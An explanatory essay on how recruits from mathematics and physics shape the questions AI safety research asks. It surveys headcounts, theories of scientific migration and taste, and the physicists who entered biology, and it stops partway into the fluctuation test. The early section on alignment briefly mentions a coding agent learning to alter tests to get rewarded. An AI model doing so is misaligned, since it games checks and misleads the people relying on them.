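# How recruits from mathematics and physics shape the questions AI safety research asks

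## Who has moved into AI safety from mathematics and physics?

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems by technical or social means. The field is young and has few university departments of its own, so most people in it trained in something else. Many came from computer science. Others came from mathematics and physics and helped found several of the field's organisations, and a new group of mathematicians began to join them in 2026. This is a disciplinary migration, in which researchers move from one field into another and bring their methods and standards with them. It may affect problem choice, which is how a researcher or field decides which questions to work on.

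### Networks, training and alignment

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Text or an image enters the network as a list of numbers. Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f. A unit with two inputs x₁ and x₂ outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where b is another adjustable number. The units are arranged in layers, and the output of each layer is the input of the next. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights, and its final output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text.

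Training sets the weights, which start out random. The developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. A program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, the weights w become w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the size of the step. The program repeats this many times. A language model first learns to predict text this way, and later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished network behaves, and its developers can read every weight and still not know why it gave a particular answer. This position is odd for an engineer but more familiar to a physicist, who often knows the equations for the parts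 of a system and has to work out the behaviour of the whole.

Alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. This is difficult because the training loss only approximates what developers want, so a network can score well in ways they didn't intend. A coding agent rewarded whenever its program passes the tests may learn to alter the tests. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the worst risks to misaligned systems that can make and carry out plans that would take away humanity's influence over the world. The guide also lists misuse by governments and others as a grave risk, which alignment does not prevent because a misused system does what its user intends.

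AI safety work falls roughly into five kinds. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents, meant to prepare for aligning very capable AI. Interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Evaluations test what a system can do and what it tends to do when it has the choice. Oversight research looks for ways for people to supervise work they could not check unaided, often with the help of other AI systems. Governance covers laws, standards and institutions.

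80,000 Hours places technical AI safety work on a spectrum from experiments on current systems to mathematical reasoning about future ones. It tells readers with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science that they will probably suit the theoretical end. This advice makes it harder to infer people's preferences from their training, since a mathematician who works on theory may have followed the guide rather than chosen the work for its beauty.

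The recruits have brought some vocabulary from the older sciences, including "toy model" and "mechanism". A toy model is a deliberately simplified system, small enough to understand fully, which researchers study hoping that what they learn will apply to the real one. The standard example in physics is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point either up or down. It leaves out nearly everything about iron but still accounts for how a magnet loses its magnetism when heated. A mechanism is an account of how the parts of a system interact to produce its behaviour. For a network that continues a repeated phrase correctly, a mechanism might consist of one component that finds the earlier occurrence and another that copies what came next.

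Research taste is a trained sense of which problems are worth working on and which answers are satisfying. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, selects for and tries to develop three qualities: taste, depth of knowledge and breadth of knowledge. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues say that taste includes choosing questions and hypotheses, measuring progress and deciding when to abandon a line of work. Scholars in that cohort rated their own improvement in taste at an average of 1.35 points out of ten, compared with 1.93 for breadth of knowledge. These are self-assessments over a few months, but they are compatible with the idea that taste forms slowly and that people bring much of it with them.

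### Arrivals since 2013

Mathematicians and logicians began working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, in about 2013. MIRI invited them to workshops on questions such as how an agent could trust its own reasoning, and hired some of them, including Scott Garrabrant, Andrew Critch and Patrick LaVictoire. Garrabrant has a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Critch and LaVictoire have theirs from the University of California, Berkeley.

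Ramana Kumar took a less direct route, according to *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a set of career histories. In 2008 he began reading LessWrong, a web forum that was an early home for discussion of AI risk. He was working on a computer science doctorate in formal verification and theorem proving when he applied to join a MIRI workshop. He then collaborated with Benya Fallenstein, who later worked at MIRI, on a project that won a grant, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recruited him in the second round of hiring for its safety team. Formal verification is close to mathematical logic, so Kumar would count as a mathematician by method, though his degree would place him among the computer scientists. He had also been reading LessWrong for years before the workshop, and its view of AI risk may have shaped his choice of questions as much as theorem proving did.

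Physicists arrived somewhat later, in the second half of the 2010s, mostly through AI companies. Dario Amodei, who has a doctorate in physics from Princeton, led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. Two of the other founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, trained as theoretical physicists. In 2020 they and their colleagues showed that a language model's loss falls along a regular curve, a power law, as the model, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. The result helped companies plan larger models, and few people would call it safety research. These physicists are better described as having moved into AI as a whole, with safety among their reasons.

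Some prominent interpretability researchers come from mathematics or physics, but not all do. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned much of his research group towards interpretability, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, has a mathematics degree from Cambridge. But Chris Olah, the researcher most responsible for the style of interpretability that reconstructs a network's mechanisms piece by piece, has no university degree, so a physics education cannot fully explain the field's interest in mechanisms.

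Physicists also run MATS, one of the main routes into the field. According to the staff biographies it publishes, chief executive Ryan Kidd has a doctorate in physics from the University of Queensland, his co-founder Christian Smith studied particle physics at Stanford and did research at CERN, and Laura Vaughan, who leads the research team, studied physics at Waterloo. Several of the research managers also have physics degrees, including two who specialised in plasma physics. Physics is not the norm throughout the organisation, though, and their colleagues include a former diplomat, a marine scientist, a lawyer and a baseball analyst.

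The academic training of the MATS executive could matter, because in winter 2023–24 the executive chose the mentors and the mentors chose the scholars. Interpretability featured in 52% of that cohort's presentations, but Rocket and colleagues reported a plan to reduce its dominance in later cohorts.

A more theoretical group became visible in 2024, when ILIAD, a conference on the mathematical theory of alignment, first met in Berkeley. Its members include Jesse Hoogland, who studied theoretical physics in Amsterdam, Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer from the University of Melbourne, and Paul Riechers, who has a doctorate in physics. Hoogland and Murfet were already MATS mentors the winter before the conference. Younger researchers have followed, including Einar Urdshals, who according to ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* completed a doctorate in theoretical physics at Chalmers and then took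 up singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how networks learn. Like Kumar, Urdshals changed fields through a field-building programme, in this case AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme that led Urdshals to interpretability and agent foundations.

The most recent arrivals, in 2025 and 2026, include the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman, with his institute, and people earlier in their careers. The technical fellows in ERA Fellowship's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* include Girish Gupta, who studies the internal mechanisms of large AI systems and has a background in theoretical physics and a decade of experience in investigative journalism. ARENA (2026) reports that its summer course in machine learning skills for safety work had its most academically senior intake so far, with participants from fields including particle physics, neuroscience and epidemiology. Earlier intakes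 had leaned towards mid-career software engineers.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* includes Alistair Letcher, a doctoral student at Oxford with a background in pure mathematics. Letcher studies learning by several interacting agents and how to extract an agent's implicit beliefs about the world. Letcher also considers alignment between AI and humanity less pressing than alignment between the owners of AI and everyone else. One case cannot establish what mathematicians in general prefer, but this one shows that someone trained in mathematics can take a political view of the problem.

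### Headcounts and degrees

The field is small. 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people were working in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or its future. Rocket and colleagues put the number of technical researchers at about 500 at the time of their winter 2023–24 programme. By September 2025, organisations devoted to AI safety employed very roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. These totals leave out academics who work on the same problems without using the label, and they can include staff at broad institutes for whom safety is a small part of the job. Olson (2026) suggested in a March newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. This rough estimate,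 based on company staffing, is lower than the 2025 total but of the same order as the technical figure.

There appears to be no representative count of AI safety researchers by discipline. A few figures on degrees exist, but most give the level and not the subject. In a comment under *How to become an AI safety researcher*, an Anthropic employee tallied the degrees of the company's technical staff when there were 24 of them. Another commenter there worked out, mostly from websites and LinkedIn profiles, what share of research staff at three nonprofits (MIRI, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center) had at least started a doctorate. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports the highest degrees of former scholars who answered a survey.

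| Group | Source | Doctorates | Subjects of the doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 24 technical staff | *How to become an AI safety researcher*, comment | 12 held | Physics 9, philosophy 2, biology 1 |
| MIRI, research staff | *How to become an AI safety researcher*, comment | 5/11 started or held | Not recorded |
| Redwood Research, research staff | *How to become an AI safety researcher*, comment | 1/8 started or held | Not recorded |
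| Alignment Research Center, research staff | *How to become an AI safety researcher*, comment | 1/2 started or held | Not recorded |
| MATS, 63 scholars, winter 2023–24 | Rocket and colleagues | 28% held or in progress | Not recorded |
| MATS alumni who answered the survey | *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* | 20% held | Not recorded |
| ARENA, 26 participants, summer 2026 | ARENA | 12 held or in progress | Examples only, particle physics among them |

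Only Anthropic's row has a full breakdown. Physicists made up three quarters of the staff with doctorates and more than a third of all technical staff. Nobody had a doctorate in machine learning at the time of the tally, though the company hired two people with one soon afterwards. The employee who did the count thought Anthropic was unusual and did not expect the wider community to have the same make-up. Personal connections could easily account for the nine hires, since several of the founders were physicists and physicists know other physicists.

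The share of computer scientists, the obvious group for comparison, is no better known. Among the 12 Anthropic staff without doctorates, computer science graduates were the largest group. The rest had studied physics, mathematics, engineering or biology, except for one person whose highest qualification was a high-school equivalency certificate. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) gathered answers from about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. In a later exchange with MATS, the survey team quoted one respondent's complaint that computer scientists who know little about human nature dominate alignment. The team thought the remark captured what many others had written but said it could not vouch for the claim's accuracy. The remark is evidence of how the field looks to some of its members, and it fits poorly with the idea that physicists and mathematicians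 have the most influence.

AI safety programmes invite applicants from mathematics and physics, among other fields. In 2023 MATS described its ideal applicant as having postgraduate-level research experience in a field such as computer science, machine learning, mathematics or physics. By 2026 its list of fields also included policy, economics, cognitive science, biology and public health. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that people from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity have done well there, and that they need neither a doctorate nor machine learning experience. These statements do not show how many people from each field applied or were accepted. Selection is also strict, with MATS accepting 15% of 429 applicants for its winter 2023–24 research phase and ARENA receiving 571 applications for the 2026 course that 26 people finished. A cohort's make-up therefore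 reflects the selectors' judgement as well as the applicants' interests.

The programmes could close much of this gap by publishing the subject of each applicant's and participant's last degree. But physicists and mathematicians also go into finance, software and all kinds of machine learning, so showing that AI safety draws on them unusually heavily would also require the same figures for machine learning researchers who do not work on safety.

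## How does scientific training affect which problems look worth solving?

A complete count of degrees would only show who works on AI safety. Showing that training affects the questions people ask requires a mechanism by which it could do so, and evidence that the mechanism operated. Sociologists and philosophers of science have described several such mechanisms. No single piece of evidence is conclusive alone, so the last column of the table gives a rival explanation for each.

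| Route | Observable sign | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction: a field draws people who enjoy its kind of problem | Newcomers turn down important topics that lack the appeal they are used to | They doubt that the topics are important |
| Tools: newcomers use the methods they already know | The same method appears in their work before and after the move | The method suits the new problem |
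| Standards: newcomers want a proof, an exact law, a prediction or a working fix | People with different training stop at different points on the same problem | The problem allows only some kinds of answer |
| Approval: newcomers write for judges in their old field | They publish in its journals and stress results it would admire | The new field has few journals |
| Succession: students and funders follow the early recruits | Later projects and grants extend the founders' questions | The founders chose good questions |

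### Why scientists change fields

New research areas often begin when scientists move into a neglected subject and apply ideas and techniques they learned elsewhere. The sociologist Michael Mulkay made this argument, notably in *Conceptual Displacement and Migration in Science* (1974). A standard case is radio astronomy, which physicists built up after the Second World War with skills and equipment from radar. As researchers in a field reach agreement, fewer interesting questions and jobs remain, and some researchers leave. An influx of physicists may therefore reflect conditions in physics as much as the attractions of the new subject. The evidence comes mostly from histories of successful fields, since historians rarely write about migrations that came to nothing.

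In *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, Ben-David and Collins (1966) put more weight on jobs. They compared France, Germany, Britain and the United States to explain why experimental psychology first became a discipline in Germany, although the necessary ideas were available elsewhere. German physiology had high prestige but few vacant chairs, while philosophy had vacancies but less scientific prestige. Wilhelm Wundt, who had trained in medicine and physiology, took a chair in philosophy and used laboratory experiments to study questions about the mind. His students could then become psychologists from the start. Historians have disputed parts of this account, but the comparison is better evidence than a single case because the countries had similar ideas and different posts available. A similar explanation for AI safety would begin with the shortage of permanent posts in theoretical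 physics and pure mathematics.

Most changes of subject are less dramatic. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who studied the problem choices of American astronomers between 1950 and 1975, treated each scientist as working on a set of problems, so a scientist can add a new one without giving up the old ones. On this view, a number theorist who writes one paper on AI and continues with number theory has hardly migrated.

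Braun (2012), in *Why do Scientists Migrate?*, sorted the explanations for migration into three groups: curiosity, competition for reputation, and the influence of networks of leading scientists. Sociologists disagree about who moves first. Pierre Bourdieu expected newcomers to go where they would face fewer competitors, while Scott Frickel and Neil Gross thought eminent scientists could better afford strange ideas. Braun combined these motives in a simple formula for what a field offers a scientist:

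U = wR + (1 − w)S

R is the reputation the scientist expects to gain in the field, S is the resources they expect, mainly employment, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much they care about reputation relative to resources. Braun then multiplied U by m, another number between 0 and 1, which measures how well the field's methods seem to solve its problems.

Suppose a mathematician expects 8 units of reputation and 3 of resources from staying in mathematics, and 4 of reputation and 8 of resources from moving to AI safety, with m equal in both. If w, the weight on reputation, is 0.8, mathematics scores 7.0 and AI safety 4.8. If w is 0.3, the scores are 4.5 and 6.8. Two people with identical training could make opposite choices because one needs a job. Braun offered the formula as a guide for research and did not fit it to data. It covers only the decision to move, so someone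 who moves for the salary may still choose problems by taste.

### What counts as an answer

Scientists also learn when to stop investigating a problem. Karin Knorr Cetina, a sociologist who spent long periods observing laboratories, described in *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* how physicists ran particle collision experiments at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. An experiment could last eight to twenty years but collect data for only a few periods of several months. In one search for the top quark, then undiscovered, the physicists expected about 40 genuine events among six million preselected candidates. They therefore spent most of their time studying how the apparatus behaved and how it could produce misleading results. When something went wrong, they set up a study to find the cause.

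The physicists treated theoretical disagreement the same way. In early 1991 they had about 45 rival sets of functions describing the contents of the proton, and they preferred to run their calculations with all of them and count the spread of the results as an uncertainty. Knorr Cetina remarked that rival theories in sociology or molecular biology lead to arguments and camps, never to an error calculation.

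When a reaction failed, the molecular biologists she observed, by contrast, tried several variations of the procedure until one worked, often without learning why the original had failed. When a language model misbehaves, a researcher with the physicists' habit would presumably look for the cause, while one with the biologists' habit would change the training and test again.

However, the biologists had good reasons for their habit. They knew too little about the organism for a long investigation to be worthwhile, and if a piece of engineered DNA produced the wrong protein, they had to rebuild it because they could not correct for the error by calculation. The physicists could calculate how their detector would respond. So the difference may come from the material as much as from the training. Knorr Cetina compared people who stayed in their own fields, so her observations cannot show whether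 a physicist who moves to another subject keeps the habits of physics.

Philosophers use the term "scientific imperialism" when discussing how newcomers affect the field they enter. In *Scientific Imperialism*, Mäki distinguished three forms. Imperialism of scope means trying to explain things that researchers in another discipline consider their own subject, as economists did with family life. Imperialism of style means exporting one discipline's techniques and standards to another. Imperialism of standing means gaining prestige and resources at another discipline's expense.

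Mäki was replying to critics who considered such expansion harmful almost by definition. John Dupré described it as pushing a good idea far beyond its original domain, often to where it explains little. Mäki answered that nobody can measure the distance between two subjects in advance, since apple trees and galaxies seem far apart but Newton's laws cover both. Steve Clarke and Adrian Walsh worried that a colonised discipline would miss progress it would otherwise have made. Mäki replied that outsiders can also break up a local monopoly on ideas, and that the receiving field sometimes invites them because it is dissatisfied with its own methods. AI safety programmes' invitations to physicists and mathematicians fit that description.

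Mäki accepted a discipline's expansion into another field under four conditions. The newcomers should seek real unity in the world and not just a neat derivation, state their uncertainties, avoid explaining trivial things at the expense of important ones, and win by argument instead of prestige. The condition about importance is the most relevant to AI safety, where an elegant theory could cover idealised agents or small networks but miss the behaviour that makes large systems dangerous. Mäki's case is conceptual, though, and he did not count how often such expansions succeed.

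### The case for simple models

Many physicists would defend their taste for simplicity by saying that it works. Philosophers disagree about what researchers can learn from a toy model. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) argues that the purpose of toy models is to give individual scientists understanding. It distinguishes embedded toy models, which belong to a larger theory, from autonomous ones, which do not. If certain conditions hold, an embedded model can show how something actually happens. For example, a model of the Sun with a single planet is based on Newtonian mechanics, so a physicist knows what the missing planets would change. An autonomous model sometimes shows only how something could happen.

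The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a standard example in Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, illustrates the weaker kind of understanding. Two groups of agents live on a grid, and an agent moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. The grid usually ends up sharply divided, even when every agent would be content in a mixed neighbourhood. The model shows that mild preferences can produce segregation, but not that they did so in any actual city.

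Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, was more positive about toy models. On this view, a very simple model trades precision for generality, and it can represent its subject accurately without closely resembling it, as long as researchers interpret it properly.

Physicists have an especially good reason to trust some simple models. Near the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, most microscopic details stop affecting its large-scale behaviour, and a fluid near its critical point follows the same mathematical laws as the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Philosophers call such models minimal models because they keep only the features that matter. Physicists can often show by calculation which details can be ignored. Someone who applies the same approach to neural networks needs a comparable argument for ignoring size, training data and architecture.

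### Beauty as a guide

The philosopher James McAllister argued that scientists learn their taste from experience. As Desmet summarises his view, they favour an aesthetic property in proportion to the empirical success of established theories that have it. If symmetrical theories keep passing their tests, physicists come to find symmetry attractive and expect it of the next theory. Desmet applied this to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's alternative theory of gravitation, and argued that taste as well as evidence helps explain its poor reception in Britain in the 1920s. In *Scientists' Aesthetic Preferences Among Theories*, McAllister also treated aesthetic preferences as a conservative force during scientific revolutions, since taste formed by the success of old theories is slow to adjust when new ones succeed.

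If McAllister is right, scientists who change fields bring a taste that summarises a long record of successes in the old field and contains no information about the new one. A physicist's preference for symmetry may be well founded in particle physics but arbitrary when applied to language models. It could be useful there too, but someone would have to test it.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder doubts that this kind of taste still works even in physics. In Erraticus' *In Physics, Beauty Doesn't Equal Truth* (2018), she argued that physicists select theories for simplicity, elegance and naturalness, which roughly means that a theory has no unexplained very large or very small numbers. She accepted that the approach was worth trying, because the best existing theories are beautiful in some of these ways. But she saw no major breakthrough in the foundations of physics after 40 years and billions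 of dollars of experiments, which had found no support for the beautiful ideas. However, the decisive experiments may need energies that no machine can reach, in which case uglier theories would have fared no better. Her argument is strongest against continuing to trust a preference after its predictions fail.

Fu offers a more modest defence in *Beauty Leads to Truth*, interpreting the slogan to mean that an inconsistent theory cannot be true. Researchers can use this principle to discard inconsistent theories when they have no new data, but it would not help them choose between two consistent theories or between two research problems.

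Taste is also hard to observe. In *The Knowledge Machine*, Strevens argued that beauty guides scientists' thinking, but that the rules of scientific argument keep appeals to beauty out of journals and conference talks. A paper therefore seldom reveals that its author chose the problem for its elegance, and researchers' letters, interviews and informal posts are better sources.

### What physicists and biologists find beautiful

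*Beauty is truth* (Spencer, 2022) describes a large survey that asked scientists about these preferences. The survey team invited 22,840 scientists at 233 universities and institutes in India, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, and 3,442 completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 15.2%. The team presented it as a study of work and well-being to avoid attracting only people who care about beauty. Respondents chose the qualities they associated with beauty in their scientific work.

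| Quality | Physicists | Biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 68% | 43% |
| Elegance | 65% | 54% |
| Hidden order or patterns | 63% | 57% |
| Inner logic of systems | 62% | 58% |
| Symmetry | 61% | 29% |
| Complexity | 37% | 54% |
| Pleasing colours or shapes | 21% | 40% |

Physicists were about twice as likely as biologists to choose symmetry, and much more likely to choose simplicity. The two groups chose hidden order and the inner logic of systems at nearly the same rate, and these are close to what researchers look for when they seek a mechanism. An interest in mechanisms is therefore poor evidence of a physicist's influence, and a search for symmetries or a very simple law would be better.

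Scientists can find simplicity beautiful without trusting it as a guide to truth. Ritz and Vaidyanathan reported in *Aha = wow* that physicists split almost evenly on whether beautiful mathematics is a guide to truth, with 35% agreeing and 34% disagreeing. Only 23% thought elegant theories were more likely to be correct than inelegant ones, while 42% disagreed. 77% rejected the physicist Paul Dirac's claim that beauty in equations matters more than agreement with experiment. In *Beauty in Science*, Vaidyanathan reported that 27% of physicists and biologists together agreed that beautiful mathematics guides scientists to truth. Physicists are more inclined to believe this than biologists, but most do not endorse it.

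Beauty could still affect which problems scientists choose without affecting what they believe, since a person may enjoy symmetrical problems and judge the answers strictly by experiment. Vaidyanathan (2022) reported that most of the scientists said beauty drew them into science. This suggests some of the difference between the disciplines existed before training, with people who like symmetry choosing physics. Personality may also play a part. *Individual differences in scientists' aesthetic disposition, aesthetic experiences, and aesthetic sensitivity* (Jacobi, Varga and colleagues, 2024) linked scientists' personality traits to their experience of beauty at work. To separate selection from training, researchers would have to question the same students before and after their degrees.

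In *Aesthetic experiences and flourishing in science*, Jacobi, Varga and Vaidyanathan (2022) surveyed physicists and biologists because the two fields were already known for distinct approaches to aesthetics. They cautioned against generalising to all scientists. They did not sample mathematics departments, so the survey provides no direct evidence about mathematicians' taste.

### A mathematician looks for a "cool" problem

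In 2022 a graduate student in mathematics asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as they can, *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*. The student thought the work would be valuable but could work on a problem only if the mathematics was "cool/aesthetic/elegant". They had taken a semester of machine learning and read roughly five AI safety papers, none of which appealed to them. When someone asked how they balanced coolness against impact, they replied that importance did not motivate them intellectually at all.

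Some replies recommended agent foundations, including Scott Garrabrant's work on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and Vanessa Kosoy's theories of learning agents. The student called these "solid 'maybe's" after a series of noes. Another reply suggested studying the mathematical theory of learning and the theory of causality, two mature subjects that might prove relevant, because AI safety had no accepted formalism of its own. An interpretability researcher with a pure mathematics degree described taking apart a trained network, which is mostly a stack of matrix multiplications, and said the work had an aesthetic appeal similar to that of pure mathematics. The student enjoyed the papers but was unsure whether they contained enough mathematics.

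The student was less drawn to corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. They found the idea useful, but the mathematics felt "almost like an afterthought". Their favourite in one list of suggestions was an argument about simulated worlds, which they also thought was the least practical. The student ranked the same topics in nearly opposite orders by taste and by usefulness.

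The student later clarified that they liked asking whether an algorithm of a given speed could solve a given mathematical problem, whereas AI safety more often required turning a messy practical problem into a mathematical one first. Some of the people who replied enjoyed that work and saw corrigibility as a mathematical subject that still lacked definitions. A field's stage of development therefore affects which mathematicians it attracts, since people who like building theories can start early while people who like solving well-defined problems may have to wait. One person predicted that AI safety would gradually need more problem solvers and advised the student to check back.

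Another reply mentioned Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. Jan Leike, then an alignment leader at OpenAI, had persuaded him to spend a year there. Aaronson too had needed an intriguing problem, because being told the work was important was not enough. He considered working on a theory of learning when one wrong query could be fatal, how computationally hard it is to find an explanation for a network's output, and ways for weaker agents to check stronger ones. All three are AI safety problems expressed in the language of computational complexity, his speciality.

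The thread is good evidence that some people judge problems by how appealing they find them, since the student stated that criterion openly and applied it to particular topics. It is weak evidence about the field as a whole because it has only one questioner, the replies came from people who chose to answer, and a mathematician who finds nothing appealing may stay away and leave the agenda unchanged. Taste changes an agenda when people join and then select or reshape the problems, as Aaronson was free to do.

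### A test for particular research programmes

Critics accuse some alignment researchers of streetlighting, which means working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on rather than because it matters most. Even when they are right, scientific training may not be the reason, since anyone may prefer an easier problem. Similarly, the physicists of the phage group, who studied viruses that infect bacteria, may have chosen a simple organism because of their training or because it was the best available way to study genetics. Four questions help to tell these explanations apart.

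1. **Did the method come before the question?** Training is a plausible cause if researchers used the method in their old field and formulated the safety question only after they arrived. If they identified the question first and then had to learn a new method, the problem probably led.
2. **What did people with other training choose?** The comparison has to involve people who faced the same problem at about the same time, with similar money and similar access to AI systems. If they chose different questions, training becomes a more likely cause. If they converged, as Chris Olah without a degree and several physicists did on mechanisms inside networks, it becomes less likely.
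3. **What happened when the method disappointed?** Researchers whom the problem leads should change their method, or their question, when they learn that the work has little bearing on safety. If they continue and redefine success to fit the method, they are probably following their training, or protecting their investment in it.
4. **Would funding, access or publication predict the same choice?** A researcher without access to large models may study small ones whatever their degree. A grant that paid for a topic before the physicists arrived is also a better explanation than their physics.

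The comparison in the second question should count most, because the other signs can all appear when a method suits its problem. Where no comparison exists, the next best evidence is a researcher's own account from the time of the choice. A resemblance between someone's degree and their research supports only a guess. A funder could produce much better evidence by giving teams with different training the same safety problem, budget and model access, and recording the questions each team proposes before it sees the others' work.

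## What did physicists change in biology, and what did they miss?

In the best-known migration of this kind, physicists moved into biology in the 1930s and 1940s. By the late 1960s researchers knew what genes are made of and how cells read them. The historian Horace Judson called the physicists' arrival "the intellectual immigration that has mattered most to biology", and Fine, Creeggan and colleagues (2026) quote him in *The power of theory in the life sciences* when arguing that biology needs more theory. The physicists also produced elegant ideas that turned out to be wrong, and these are as useful as the successes for judging how training in physics affects the problems people choose.

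### From Bohr's lecture to *What Is Life?*

Niels Bohr, a founder of quantum mechanics, gave a lecture called "Light and Life" in Copenhagen in 1932. Classical mechanics could not explain why atoms are stable, and physicists had accepted the basic quantum rules as facts with no deeper explanation. Bohr suggested that biologists might have to accept life in the same way. He was extending his principle of complementarity, which holds that physicists need both a wave picture and a particle picture of the electron, although no experiment can show both at once. In biology, examining an organism down to its last atom would kill it, so a complete physical description might be incompatible with its being alive. Cozzoli (2024), in *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics*, notes that Bohr never turned this philosophy into a research programme.

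Max Delbrück, a young German theoretical physicist, heard the lecture and later said it had changed the course of his life. Back in Berlin he joined a small group of physicists and biologists who met privately, mostly at his mother's house. According to Chisholm (2014), in *Deep Reads*, the meetings were for people the Nazis had recently expelled from their research posts. One result was a long 1935 paper on mutation by Delbrück, the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation physicist Karl Zimmer. Historians call it the Three-Man Paper.

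The experiments behind it exposed fruit flies to X-rays and counted the mutations in their offspring. The number of mutations rose in direct proportion to the dose. If a mutation had needed two separate hits on the same gene, doubling the dose would have quadrupled the number, so the result pointed to a single event in a small target. Delbrück's contribution was a theory of the target. He proposed that a gene is a molecule with more than one stable arrangement of its atoms, and that a mutation is a jump from one arrangement to another across an energy barrier W. Heat constantly jostles the atoms, and the average wait before a chance jostle carries them over the barrier is roughly

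t = τe^(W/kT)

Here τ is the time of one atomic vibration, about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and kT is the typical energy of thermal motion at temperature T. If W is 30 times kT, the wait is about a tenth of a second, but if W is 60 times kT, it is about 36,000 years. Ordinary chemical bonds could therefore keep a gene stable over many generations and still let it change occasionally.

The paper applied physics to a question that geneticists had already asked, and a geneticist co-wrote it. Later work superseded many of its details, but Chisholm considers it more careful about what genes do in a developing organism than the book that made it famous.

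The physicist Erwin Schrödinger based *What Is Life?* (1944) on public lectures he gave in Dublin. He argued that a gene must be an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose atoms follow no repeating pattern and can therefore carry a "code-script" for the organism. He also thought that the study of life might reveal new laws of physics. Fine and colleagues treat the book as proof that a theorist can redirect experiments without new data. The chemist Max Perutz, who worked out the structure of haemoglobin, thought that the true parts of the book were not original and that most of the original parts were already known to be false when it was written.

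Both judgements could be right, because a book can recruit people without giving them correct ideas. James Watson, who studied biology as an undergraduate, said the book drew him in mainly by making Delbrück seem a "legendary figure".

### The simplest thing that reproduces

Delbrück moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, to learn genetics from the fruit fly researchers there. He wanted to know how a gene copies itself, and flies were a poor subject for this because they take more than a week to produce the next generation and have many genes and tissues. At Caltech he met Emory Ellis, a biochemist already working with bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Chisholm points out that neither the Three-Man Paper nor *What Is Life?* mentions phages.

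A phage attaches itself to a bacterium, and about half an hour later the cell bursts and releases dozens or hundreds of new phages. Phages are too small to see with a light microscope, but an experimenter can count them by diluting a sample and spreading it over a dish covered with bacteria, where each phage kills the cells around it and leaves a visible clear spot. If a millionth of a millilitre produces 50 spots, there were about 50 million phages in each millilitre. Experimenters could therefore study reproduction, which in a fly involves mating and development, by tracking a number that stayed level for half an hour and then jumped. Delbrück called phages "a fine playground for serious children who ask ambitious questions". They could give the study of heredity a simple system to work with, as the hydrogen atom had done for atomic physics.

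The choice of phages doesn't necessarily reflect a physicist's taste for toy models, since people with other training made similar choices. Olby (1990) explains in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* that viruses were the smallest particles that could reproduce with only a host cell, and that chemists had studied plant viruses intensively since the 1930s. Researchers turned to phages partly because plant viruses were hard to work with. At Caltech, a biochemist had started working on phages before the physicist did.

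Delbrück's training shows more clearly in how he organised the work. *Delbruck*, a profile in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, recounts that he and his main collaborator, Salvador Luria, set aside the previous 25 years of other people's phage results and began again. The researchers who gathered around them, the phage group, concentrated on seven phages that infect the bacterium *E. coli*, T1 to T7, so laboratories could compare their numbers directly. From 1945 Delbrück taught the methods at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor. *Return to Caltech* (1993), a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Delbrück, reports that until 1953 about as many recruits to phage research came from the biological sciences as from the physical sciences.

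### How the fluctuation test worked

The group's most famous early result settled an old argument among bacteriologists. Adding phage to a dense culture of bacteria kills nearly all of them, but a few survive and their descendants are resistant. Félix d'Herelle, one of the discoverers of phages, thought contact with the virus made some bacteria resistant. Others, including the Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet, thought resistant mutants were already there and the virus only killed the rest. It was hard to tell which view was right because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to add the virus.

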